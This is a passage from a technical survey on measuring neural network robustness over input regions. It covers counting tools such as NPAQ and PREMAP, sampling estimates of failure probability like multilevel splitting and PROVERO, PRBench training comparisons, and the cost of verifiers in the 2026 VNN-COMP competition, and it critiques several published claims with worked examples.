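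*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) counts failures in binarized networks, whose inputs, hidden values and hidden-layer weights are all −1 or 1. The paper's tool, NPAQ, takes one or more of these networks and a logical description of a failure, and estimates how many inputs match the description.

NPAQ first turns each neuron into a condition on bits. One neuron in the paper's example switches on if x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87, where each input is −1 or 1. With inputs written as 0 and 1 instead, the sum must be at least 1.065, so at least two of the three must be 1. NPAQ then uses small sorting circuits to encode these "at least" conditions as a formula that a SAT solver can process.

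The circuits add variables that can distort the count. For the condition that x₁ and x₃ are both 1, the formula has two solutions even though only one pair of input values meets the condition, because one of the added variables can take either value. NPAQ therefore uses projected counting, which counts distinct inputs and ignores the added variables.

The formula usually has too many solutions to list, so NPAQ uses an existing approximate counter. It randomly divides the solutions into many small groups of similar size, lists the solutions in one group with a SAT solver, and multiplies by the number of groups. The user chooses an error factor and a confidence level. In most of the tests, the factor was 1.8 and the confidence 80%, which guarantees that

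true count ÷ 1.8 ≤ estimate ≤ true count × 1.8

with a probability of at least 80%. Unlike the result from CountingProVe, this is a relative error, so the estimate is also informative when failures are very rare.

For the robustness test, Baluta and colleagues reduced MNIST digits to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. For each of 30 test images, they counted how many ways of flipping a few pixels made the network mislabel the image. Their largest network had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons and an accuracy of 88%. On average, it mislabeled 13.2% of the images within two flips of the original and 38.7% of those exactly five flips away. The second average is less reliable because the tool reached its 24-hour limit on 17 of the 30 images.

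This test didn't need an approximate counter. There are about 75 million ways to flip five of 100 pixels, and the largest network has 51,410 parameters. Running that network on all of these images would give the exact count. It would take about four trillion multiplications and additions, which a modern processor can do in minutes.

The same test compared ordinary networks with networks trained on adversarial examples. The adversarially trained networks had more estimated failures in 11 of 16 comparisons, and Baluta and colleagues conclude that the ordinary networks are more robust in those cases. The guarantee doesn't establish this because the estimates are too close together. If each can be off by a factor of 1.8, one must be more than 1.8² = 3.24 times the other to show which true count is larger, and the largest ratio in these comparisons was below 2.

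NPAQ is more useful when the inputs are too numerous to check one by one. Its authors used it to estimate how many census records, encoded in 66 bits, would have their predicted income rise from at most $50,000 to more than that if only the recorded gender changed. For a network with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, NPAQ took 16 minutes to produce an estimate of about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ records. Tightening the error factor to 1.1 gave 1.45 × 10¹⁸ but took more than three hours, so the faster estimate was much more accurate than its guarantee required.

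### PREMAP: enclosing the set with polytopes

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the set of passing inputs itself. The tool takes a ReLU network, a box of inputs and linear conditions on the outputs. It can return an inner set, which contains only inputs whose outputs meet the conditions, or an outer set, which contains all such inputs in the box. Each is a union of non-overlapping polytopes.

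We can work through the method on the two-input network from the first section, which outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose an input passes if the output is at least 1. The first ReLU is always active. The second receives z = x₁ − x₂, which lies between −1 and 1, so its output is at least 0 and at most (z + 1)/2. This gives

x₁ + x₂ ≤ output ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5

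An input certainly passes if the left side is at least 1. These inputs form the inner set, which covers half of the square. An input can pass only if the right side is at least 1. The inputs that meet this condition form the outer set, which covers five sixths of the square. The violation rate is therefore between 16.7% and 50%.

Splitting the second ReLU into its two states removes the approximation. The output is x₁ + x₂ where x₁ ≤ x₂ and 2x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂. The passing inputs now form two polytopes that together cover exactly 62.5% of the square, so the violation rate is 37.5%.

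On larger networks, the tool repeatedly splits the part with the largest estimated gap between the approximation and the true set, using an input coordinate or a ReLU for each split. Splitting on coordinates works better for networks with few inputs, while images require splitting on ReLUs. With enough ReLU splits, the sets become exact. The tool also uses gradient descent to adjust the slopes of the linear bounds, which enlarges the inner set or shrinks the outer one.

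To prove that at least a certain share of the region passes, we need the inner set, because the outer set may contain failures. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network for avoiding vertical collisions between aircraft, with four inputs and one hidden layer of 21 neurons. The region contained situations in which one aircraft climbs, the other descends, and the correct advice is "clear of conflict". In 5.6 seconds, their tool found six polytopes that cover 90.8% of the region, and the network gives the correct advice everywhere inside them. The other 9.2% may also pass, because the tool stops once it reaches its 90% target.

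The inner set's reported volume may depend on sampling, but the proof that every input in the set passes doesn't. The published algorithm estimates volumes from random points, while its soundness proof assumes exact volumes. Computing exact volumes is feasible with four inputs but not with hundreds of pixels, so percentages for images are estimates. On an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons, a leading verifier couldn't determine whether the label was stable at ε = 0.04. PREMAP reported after three seconds that two polytopes covered 100% of the box. That figure doesn't prove that the network is robust throughout the box, because sampling could miss a small uncovered part that contains adversarial examples.

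### When a small rate is misleading

In high dimensions, a failing set with almost no volume can be close to every input. For example, if the region is the unit box of 784-pixel images and a network fails on exactly those images whose pixels all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the violation rate (their share of the region) is 0.8^784, or about 10^−76. Random tests would almost certainly miss these images, but every image in the region has a failing neighbour that an attacker can reach by changing each pixel by at most 0.1.

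For the same reason, a rate for a large box is weak evidence of the rates for the smaller boxes inside it. Raising ε from 0.06 to 0.07 for all 784 pixels multiplies the volume by more than 10^52, so nearly all the images in the larger box lie outside the smaller one.

The rate also gives every input the same weight, even those that could not occur in practice. Baluta and colleagues tested networks with a trojan, a hidden behavior trained into a network so that it returns the attacker's chosen label when a certain pattern appears in the image. In one network with 100 hidden neurons, the pattern worked on 68% of test images but only 5.8% of all possible images that contain it. Anyone who looked only at the second number would greatly underestimate the attack. Counting methods can give inputs different weights, but Baluta and colleagues left this for future work.

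### Using the failing set

A failure rate doesn't show where the failures are. An engineer who has the failing set can block those inputs in operation or use them as training examples. PREMAP returns such a set if we apply it to the failing outputs. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) gives a weaker guarantee but needs only samples. It divides the region into boxes and classifies a box as safe if all the sampled inputs in it pass. Some inputs in these boxes may still fail, but for up to 10,000 safe boxes, about 2,760 samples per box are enough to guarantee, with 99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of each box fails.

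*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses failing sets to train a network that certifies a controller, such as one for a robot arm. The network assigns a number to every state of the arm, and the states with a number of at most 0 form the certified region. A state in this region fails if the arm breaks a safety rule there or if its next state is outside the region.

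Earlier training methods used gradient attacks, which find failures one at a time. Clement and colleagues instead train a set of decision trees on sampled states to find boxes that together cover most of the failing volume. They draw new states from these boxes, check that each one really fails, and retrain the network on them. Because of this check, a box that also contains passing states only wastes some samples. When the search stops finding failures, they check the whole domain with a mixed integer program, and only this step proves the certificate.

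| Task | State variables | Safe states certified, with attacks | Safe states certified, with boxes | Total time, with attacks | Total time, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 150 minutes | 1,729 s |
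| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The figures are averages over three training runs. For the unicycle and the robot arm, the standard deviation of the time with attacks was larger than the average, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain. On the robot arm, random sampling without boxes produced no proven certificate in 5,000 training steps, whereas training with boxes needed about 2,100. The cart with a pole was the only task on which the boxes certified a slightly smaller region. Clement and colleagues attribute this to the curved boundary of its failing set, which boxes with sides parallel to the axes fit poorly.

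## Estimating the probability of failure by sampling

Computing exact violation rates and sound volume bounds is feasible only for small networks. If an estimate is enough, we can run a network of any size on random inputs and count the failures.

For an input x, we draw a perturbed input y from a chosen noise distribution, such as the uniform distribution over all inputs within ε of x. The failure probability of x is

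p(x) = Pr[label(y) ≠ label(x)]

and its probabilistic robustness is 1 − p(x). Some definitions compare label(y) with the true label instead.

Two common summaries of p(x) over a dataset are the average of 1 − p(x) and the share of inputs for which p(x) is at most a tolerance t. If 1% of the images always fail and the rest never do, the average is 99%, the same as if every image failed 1% of the time. But at t = 0.5%, the share is 99% in the first case and 0% in the second.

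On the toy network with ε = 1.5 and uniform noise, p(x) is the violation rate within 1.5 of x, so p(1) is again one sixth. In general, p(x) is (1.5 − |x|)/3 if |x| is below 1.5, and 0 otherwise. For inputs spread uniformly from −4 to 4, the average failure probability is 9.4%, and 66.25% of inputs have a failure probability of at most 5%. Adversarial frequency is much higher, at 37.5%, because it counts an input in full even if only a tiny share of its neighbours has a different label.

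### Three million runs for one in a million

The simplest estimate of p(x) is the share of n random draws that fail. If none of them fail, p is probably small, but it may not be zero. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about

3/n

A sample of 300 draws without a failure shows that the probability of failure is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million such draws. Baluta and colleagues measured an average of 0.003 seconds per run on large image classifiers, so three million runs take two and a half hours for a single image.

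Estimating a small failure probability p takes even more runs than bounding it. After n runs, the standard error as a fraction of p is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires 100/p runs, or 100 million when p = 10⁻⁶.

### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduced this cost for very rare failures. Their method breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It uses the network's scores to measure how close a perturbed input is to failing:

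s(y) = highest score of any other class − score of the original label

An input fails when s(y) reaches 0. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N perturbed inputs from the noise distribution and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of them reach. If more than a tenth have already failed, set the level to 0 instead. Record the share that reach the level.
3. Discard the inputs below the level and copy the survivors until there are N again.
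4. Move each copy by M small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. The steps follow the noise distribution, so the copies spread out over all the perturbations above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level is 0, then multiply the recorded shares.

On the toy network, let x = 1.497. The perturbed inputs lie between −0.003 and 2.997, and those below 0 fail, so p is 0.001. The 10% of inputs closest to failing lie below 0.297. After the copies spread out between −0.003 and 0.297, the 10% closest to failing lie below 0.027. After they spread out again below 0.027, the closest 10% lie below 0. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. With 1,000 inputs per level, about 100 reach each new level, whereas simple sampling with 1,000 draws would find one failure on average.

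If no failures exist, the level never reaches 0, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero. Any estimate above zero comes with a failing input, which proves that the network isn't robust at x, but an estimate of zero, like a failed attack, doesn't prove that it is robust.

The method saves more runs of the network when failures are rarer. In their first experiment, Webb and colleagues used N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, so each level took about 10 million runs. At p = 10⁻⁶, six levels take about 60 million runs, not much less than the 100 million that simple sampling needs for a 10% error. At p = 10⁻¹⁰, ten levels take about 100 million runs, while simple sampling would need a trillion.

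That experiment used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A complete verifier had already checked 500 properties of the network and found that 172 could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172 and reported a failure probability of zero for the other 328. Simple sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the 172. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for simple sampling.

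The method also worked on a network with about two million parameters for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with simple sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. But the estimates are exactly right on average only if the copies spread out perfectly in step 4. Inputs with more dimensions needed more steps, and keeping a quarter or half of the inputs at each level instead of a tenth biased the estimates.

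Webb and colleagues then followed an MNIST network through 100 rounds of training for provable robustness at ε = 0.1. They estimated failure probabilities for 50 test images, with a minimum of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The training also improved robustness at ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.3 the failure probabilities started to rise again after about 20 rounds. The certification method used with this training ran out of memory at ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.3. Where both methods worked, certification gave a lower bound on the share of robust images and sampling gave an upper bound.

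### Testing against a threshold

Often we only need to know whether p is below some threshold t. PROVERO, a 2020 tool by Baluta and colleagues, tests this. The user chooses t, a gap g and a confidence level, such as 99%. With that confidence, the tool returns "yes" if p is at most t and "no" if p is above t + g. If p lies between these values, either result is acceptable.

PROVERO tests in stages because it takes few samples to tell when p is far from the threshold t. It starts with wide intervals on either side of t and halves them whenever the result is unclear. It splits the allowed 1% probability of error among the stages, so the guarantee holds for the whole sequence. For t = 0.1, g = 0.001 and a true p of 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples. Estimating p to within g/2 with a standard bound would take over 55 million.

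That comparison exaggerates the reduction in samples when failures are very rare. With t = 0.0001 and g = 0.001, PROVERO used about 80,000 samples per MNIST image, and the standard bound again required 55 million. But by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, about 4,200 samples without a failure are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that p is below t + g. PROVERO's extra samples make it less likely to reject a network wrongly. If p is exactly t, PROVERO rejects the network at most 1% of the time, whereas 4,200 samples would include at least one failure about a third of the time.

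Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 38 networks with between 3,010 and about 50 million hidden units. It gave a definite answer for more than 95% of the MNIST cases and more than 98% of the cases from ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. ERAN, a sound but incomplete verifier, timed out on all the ImageNet networks and was inconclusive for more than half of the MNIST inputs once ε exceeded 0.05. However, when ERAN succeeds, it proves that no adversarial example exists, while a "yes" from PROVERO still allows a small share of inputs to be adversarial.

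### Noise and attacks on the same networks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods by the probabilistic robustness they produce. The benchmark covers 229 trained models, 7 image datasets and 10 network architectures. These are some of the results for ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct under AutoAttack | Label kept, noise 0.03 | Label kept, noise 0.12 | Images with p ≤ 1%, noise 0.03 | Seconds per epoch |
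|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 89.82% | 3 |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 94.90% | 3 |
| On the worst of 20 noise samples (CVaR) | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 92.56% | 61 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 98.01% | 30 |
| Adversarial, KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 98.14% | 27 |
| Adversarial, aimed at noise (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 98.24% | 160 |

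AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the gradient attack that generates the training examples. KL-PGD is a variant that searches for the largest change in the output probabilities. The noise is uniform within the stated L-infinity radius. The radius "0.03" is 8/255 rounded, which is also the perturbation limit in adversarial training. AutoAttack presumably uses the same limit, since 8/255 is the usual choice for CIFAR-10.

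Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free". It raised both adversarial and probabilistic robustness, and in most cases it did better under noise than methods designed for noise. They cautiously suggest that separate methods for probabilistic robustness may have little practical use.

But the attack and noise columns have different denominators. The AutoAttack score is a share of all test images, whereas the noise scores include only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. PGD training's 46.34% corresponds to 55.3% of the correctly classified images. Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified images because keeping a wrong label isn't a useful kind of robustness. A work they quote in support would instead give such images a robustness of 0. We can do this by multiplying each noise score by the accuracy:

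| Training | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.08 | Noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| On Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial, KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |

By this count, ordinary training does better than PGD training at the smallest radius, and training on Gaussian noise, which takes little compute, does at least as well as PGD training at all three radii. KL-PGD is the best of the four methods only at radius 0.12. The claim that adversarial training is better under noise therefore depends largely on excluding the images that adversarial training causes the network to misclassify.

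Adversarial training also took about ten times as long per epoch (one pass through the training data) as ordinary training. Robustness to noise carried over less well from training images to test images, with a reported gap of 11.4 percentage points for PGD and 6.2 for ordinary training. These gaps can't have the same denominator as the noise scores, because a test score of 99.63% allows a gap of at most 0.37 points.

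The share of images with p ≤ 1% is also less certain than the averages, because Zhang and colleagues drew only 100 noise samples per image. An image with a true p of 2% has a 40% chance of failing at most once in 100 draws and therefore being counted as having p ≤ 1%.

### Does random noise matter?

The ordinary network's label stays the same for 97.64% of noisy images, but AutoAttack causes the network to misclassify every test image, so whether the network looks robust depends on the measure used.

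Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argue in *Robustness of Neural Networks* for measuring robustness with probabilities when there is no attacker. Worst-case robustness treats all inputs within ε as equally important, but a failure on an input that almost never occurs may be acceptable. Webb and colleagues add that most applications tolerate some risk, and that a network that recognises objects in front of a car will almost certainly not be perfectly robust. Its manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use.

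A tolerated risk also has to refer to the whole system, and Zhao discusses the difficulty of deriving a system's risk from its network's failure probability. For example, if a camera takes 30 images per second and the network fails on each independently with a probability of one in a million, a failure occurs about every nine hours.

Another argument is that ignoring a few bad perturbations should reduce accuracy less than defending against all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* presents a training method based on this idea, which PRBench lists as CVaR. On ResNet-18, it kept more accuracy than adversarial training, but training on uniform noise gave higher accuracy and better noise scores in a twentieth of the time.

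The main objection to estimating failure probability by sampling is that attackers don't choose inputs at random, so failures that random draws would almost never find still matter. Webb and colleagues concede that, with an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

Baluta and colleagues reply that robustness to random noise and robustness to attack are related in practice. For each image, they compared the largest ε at which PROVERO still certified a failure probability below about 0.001 with the smallest perturbation that an attack needed. With 25 images per network, the average correlation was 0.86 for PGD and 0.84 for another strong attack. Images that are harder to fool with noise therefore also tend to be harder to attack on the same network. This doesn't establish that noise ranks different networks correctly, and in a counterexample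 from PRBench, training on uniform noise raised the share of labels kept under noise at radius 0.12 from 47% to 70%, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 0%.

A low failure probability helps directly against attackers in one kind of defence, randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier returns the majority label over many noisy copies of an input, so a few adversarial examples among the copies don't change the result. Baluta and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the network with the lowest failure probability for smoothing.

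The other objection is that the result depends on the chosen noise. On the toy network, x = 1.4 fails 3.3% of the time under uniform noise, but half the time if the noise is always either −1.5 or 1.5. At radius 0.12 in PRBench, the ordinary ResNet-18 kept its label on 47% of images with uniform noise, 31% with Gaussian noise and 30% with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. The PGD-trained network's percentage varied much less, from 91% to 95%. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses this dependence with a conservative estimator for unknown noise distributions.

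### Sampling the inputs as well

So far, x has been fixed or taken from a test set. If we instead draw a new x from a region each time and then perturb it, we estimate the average failure probability over the region. The 3/n rule still applies, so three million pairs of inputs and perturbations without a failure show with 95% confidence that the average is below one in a million. This average covers inputs that nobody has tested, but it could be that low even if one input in two million failed under every perturbation.

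Mangal and colleagues instead draw both inputs independently from the data distribution and consider only pairs within ε of each other. They require the outputs of such a pair to satisfy a Lipschitz bound with high probability. But close pairs are rare in high dimensions. For two uniformly random 784-pixel images, the chance of being within 0.1 of each other is about 10⁻⁵⁶⁵. Mangal and colleagues proposed enclosing the violating pairs in polytopes and sampling inside them, but had not yet tested the algorithm. Drawing one input and perturbing it to get the other avoids relying on chance to produce close pairs.

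*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) estimated robustness separately for each class of CIFAR-10. It sampled perturbations of up to 0.04 around each of 100 images per class and estimated the probability that the confidence score changes by less than 0.07. Each class's score is the average over its images. On a network with about 800,000 parameters, each class took less than 21 minutes. Scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes.

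Levy and colleagues describe the airplane class as significantly more robust, but their guarantee doesn't support this because it allows an error of 5 percentage points, while the scores differ by at most 0.39 points. The airplane class was also easier because all its images showed one model, the Airbus A320-200. Even the 5-point guarantee depends on an assumption about the range of the scores. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sample average is far from the true average when all values lie in a known range. With 100 images and scores anywhere from 0 to 1, it gives no useful guarantee for an error of 5 points. Levy and colleagues report error probabilities below 0.16% because they assumed a much narrower range, five standard deviations on either side of the average, based on a normal distribution.

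The share of inputs with p(x) ≤ t can also describe a region. Li and colleagues plotted this share against t for generated handwritten characters and called the plot a cumulative robustness curve. Their rare-event algorithm, multilevel splitting, was too slow for most of the characters. For those, they drew 200 perturbations per character and computed the mean and standard deviation of s(y), which determine the probability that s(y) exceeds 0 if s(y) is normally distributed. They then used a regression to correct the probabilities predicted this way.

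At t = 10⁻¹⁵, their estimate of 73.5% had a standard deviation of 2.8 points over 30 repetitions. Splitting alone could process 70 characters in about the same time, and its estimate of 76.4% had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, 800 characters determine the share to within 4.8 points with 95% confidence, but only if every p is exact. The true uncertainty at t = 10⁻¹⁵ is larger, because the normal approximation is least reliable for very small p, where the estimate depends on the extreme tail.

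### Error curves for increasing noise

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure the size of the errors instead of their probability. They add Gaussian noise to a whole dataset in many trials and find the value that the average squared error stays below in 95% of them. For classifiers, the error is the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the true label. They divide this value by the error without noise and plot it against the noise level, measured in standard deviations of each input.

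With noise on every input, an MNIST network's error doubled at a noise level of 0.15, and a breast cancer classifier's doubled at 0.30. A heart disease classifier's error had not quite doubled at 1. But dividing by the original error makes networks that were inaccurate to begin with look more robust. The heart disease network's original error was 0.106, almost eight times the MNIST network's, so the MNIST error was still much smaller than that after it had doubled.

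Levene and Harris also fit an S-shaped function to each curve and compute a robustness index from its shape, ignoring its height. The index ranks a network that predicts cancer deaths as the most robust of the five they tested, although its error doubled at a noise level of 0.05, lower than for any of the others.

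## What region metrics cost as evaluation tools

We know roughly how many runs of the network we need to estimate a failure probability by sampling. Proof times are less predictable, because a solver may settle one property in a second and spend hours on a similar one without reaching an answer. The table compares the main methods, mostly with figures from earlier sections. For complete verifiers, it uses results from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which compared 13 tools.

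| What the method computes | Unit of work | Largest network reported | Typical time | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius, with the linear program of Bastani and colleagues | one input | 23-layer CIFAR-10 network | 1.5 to 15 s | upper bound on the radius |
| Local robustness, with the complete verifiers tested by Ladner and colleagues | one input and one ε | 138 million parameters | seconds to minutes | proof, counterexample or undecided |
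| Output tolerance η, with the twin encoding | one region and one ε | 5,824 hidden neurons | 1 s to 3.5 hours | proven upper bound on η |
| Safe margin, with VHAGaR | one region, one kind of change and one pair of classes | 2,077 neurons | under a minute to 3 hours | proven lower and upper bounds |
| Stable label above a confidence threshold, with the TwoSafe tool of Athavale and colleagues | one region, one ε and one τ | 500 ReLUs | 1 s to 2 hours | proof, counterexample or undecided |
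| Lipschitz certificate | one network, then one run per input | 2 billion parameters, in a network designed for it | milliseconds per input, after up to 19 hours for formally verified constants | proof for each certified input |
| Violation rate, with CountingProVe | one region and one property | 300 ReLUs | 34 minutes to 5 hours | interval with a stated confidence |
| Set of passing inputs, with PREMAP | one region | 600 neurons | 3 to 6 s | proof for every input in the set, with an estimated volume |
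| Failure probability, with PROVERO | one input and one noise distribution | about 50 million hidden units | about 80,000 runs of the network | yes or no with a stated confidence |

The times come from different computers, so only large differences between them mean much.

### From one input to a full evaluation

At the 2016 speed of 1.5 seconds per image, computing the radii for 10,000 test images on LeNet takes 4.2 hours. The CIFAR-10 network takes 10 to 15 seconds per image, or 28 to 42 hours in total. These figures cover one target label per image. Searching all nine target labels on LeNet would take about 38 hours if each search took equally long. Fine-tuning takes longer than testing because each round requires adversarial examples for all 60,000 MNIST training images, which take 25 hours to generate.

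Proving robustness across a test set can take days. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. The competition's winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. On the hardest network, it ran out of time on 1,433 images. Run one after another, these failed attempts alone would take 398 hours, or more than 16 days. Verifying a random sample of 1,000 images would cut the expected time to a tenth and estimate the certified share with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

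The time a region proof takes doesn't depend on the number of test images, but it may depend on the number of classes. VHAGaR solves a separate problem for each ordered pair of classes, and ten classes form 90 pairs. On the 2,077-neuron MNIST network, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, it averaged 4.9 minutes per pair, so all 90 take 7.4 hours. On the 550-neuron network, it ran for the full three hours per pair, which adds up to 11 days, and still left a wide gap between the bounds. With 1,000 classes, even 4.9 minutes per pair would add up to more than nine years.

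We compute a region proof once, and then only have to compare each new input's margin with the proven threshold. Local verification requires a new computation for every prediction. The MNIST queries of Tjeng and colleagues took 3.5 seconds on average, so about 7,600 of them would take 7.4 hours. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces that many in just over four minutes, and verifying its images as they arrive would require 105 computers. A Lipschitz certificate that takes 8 milliseconds is fast enough for such a camera. Retraining changes the weights, however, so we then have to recompute both the region proof and the Lipschitz constants.

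### What the competition verifiers can handle

The competition tests verifiers on tasks that each consist of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided task earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

The main track in July 2026 had 3,373 tasks on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, settled 1,551 (46%) using a gradient attack and approximate bounds, without splitting any problem into cases.

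The 93.8% measures what the verifier can do and is weak evidence of how robust the networks are, because the teams that propose the tasks choose them to be informative about verifiers. For the CIFAR-100 tasks, for example, they left out images that a fast approximate method could already verify.

The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties for VGG16, with an average limit of 20 minutes per task. Each property covers only changes to one image, and some allow only one pixel to change.

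Other tasks cover larger regions but use much smaller networks. One benchmark tests whether a safety certificate for a controller holds for every state in a bounded space. Its networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 12 of its tasks, and three settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, each with a 116-second limit. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

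The competition has no standard benchmark for global robustness, so Athavale and colleagues had to assemble their own set of networks. The 2026 competition did introduce a file format that, unlike the previous one, can describe several runs of the same network. This lets users state a two-safety property directly.

### Why some proofs take longer

The number of undecided ReLUs matters more than the total number of ReLUs, because only the undecided ones need a case distinction. This number usually grows with the size of the region and with ε, and a second copy of the network can double it.

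If the verifier splits the region by input, the number of boxes it must check can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

Loose bounds increase the time most when a property is only just true. The maximum output of the two-input network from the first section is 2. If we split the range of x₂ into n equal parts, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 + 1/n. We therefore need two parts to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5, ten parts for 2.1, and a hundred for 2.01. No number of parts is enough to prove the exact maximum of 2, although splitting the undecided ReLU proves it immediately. Lowering a confidence threshold has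 a similar effect, because the property then has to hold for inputs closer to a decision boundary.

Some methods need more computation as the number of classes grows. TwoSafe may have to solve a linear program for each ordered pair of classes, which means 20 programs for five classes and 90 for ten. It repeats this after every split.

A network's size is a poor predictor of how long a proof will take. The competition's two vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, about 1,800 times fewer than VGG16, but α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties. Part of the difference comes from the shorter time limit of 100 seconds, and transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. On three traffic-sign networks with binary weights and at most 1.8 million parameters, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36.

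Training can affect running time more than network size does. At the same settings, TwoSafe took 1.4 seconds on the activity-recognition network, which was trained with a penalty on large weights, and 6,742 seconds on the smaller ACAS Xu network. Training can also reverse the usual effect of ε. Of two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same architecture, the one trained and tested at 2/255 had 6.58% of images left undecided, compared with 1.34% for the one trained and tested at 8/255. Training for a larger ε probably leaves fewer ReLUs undecided, but the 8/255 classifier was also less accurate, at 57% compared with 84%.

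### Robust networks and networks that are easy to verify

A network can therefore score better because it is easier to verify, even if it is no more robust. For example, we can write the toy network's score for class A as x or, equivalently, as max(0, x) − max(0, −x). The Lipschitz bound is 1 for the first form and 2 for the second, the product of its two layers' spectral norms of √2. At ε = 1.5, a Lipschitz certificate requires a margin above 1.5 for the first form and above 3 for the second, so the certified share of the range from −4 to 4 falls from 62.5% to 25%, although every label and every radius is the same.

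A program called Relusplitter deliberately rewrites networks in this way, turning ReLUs that stay in one state into undecided ones without changing the network's outputs. The competition included 120 tasks with original and rewritten networks. The top two tools settled all of them, but SuperSimple settled only 52. A weak verifier could therefore give different ratings to two networks with identical outputs.

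Maleki and colleagues describe a related bias. Some training methods include a verifier's approximation in the loss, which makes that approximation tight on the trained network. A different verifier may then certify far fewer of the same images. Similarly, networks trained on ordinary gradient attacks often do well with complete verifiers but poorly with approximate ones.

A complete verifier reduces this bias but doesn't remove it as long as some images remain undecided. The six classifiers from the competition form three pairs, each with a standard network and a wider version. The last column of this table adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives the highest possible share of correct and robust images:

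| Dataset and ε | Network | Certified | Undecided | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

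In the first pair, the standard network leads by almost six percentage points in certified images. But the wide network is more robust if the same share of the undecided images is robust on both networks and that share is above about 74%. The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so none of these results establishes which network is more robust.

### Trying the cheapest verifier first

One sound proof is enough to certify an input, whichever verifier finds it. Maleki and colleagues therefore run several approximate verifiers in order of cost and stop at the first proof. With two verifiers that take T₁ and T₂ per input on average, the total time for n inputs is

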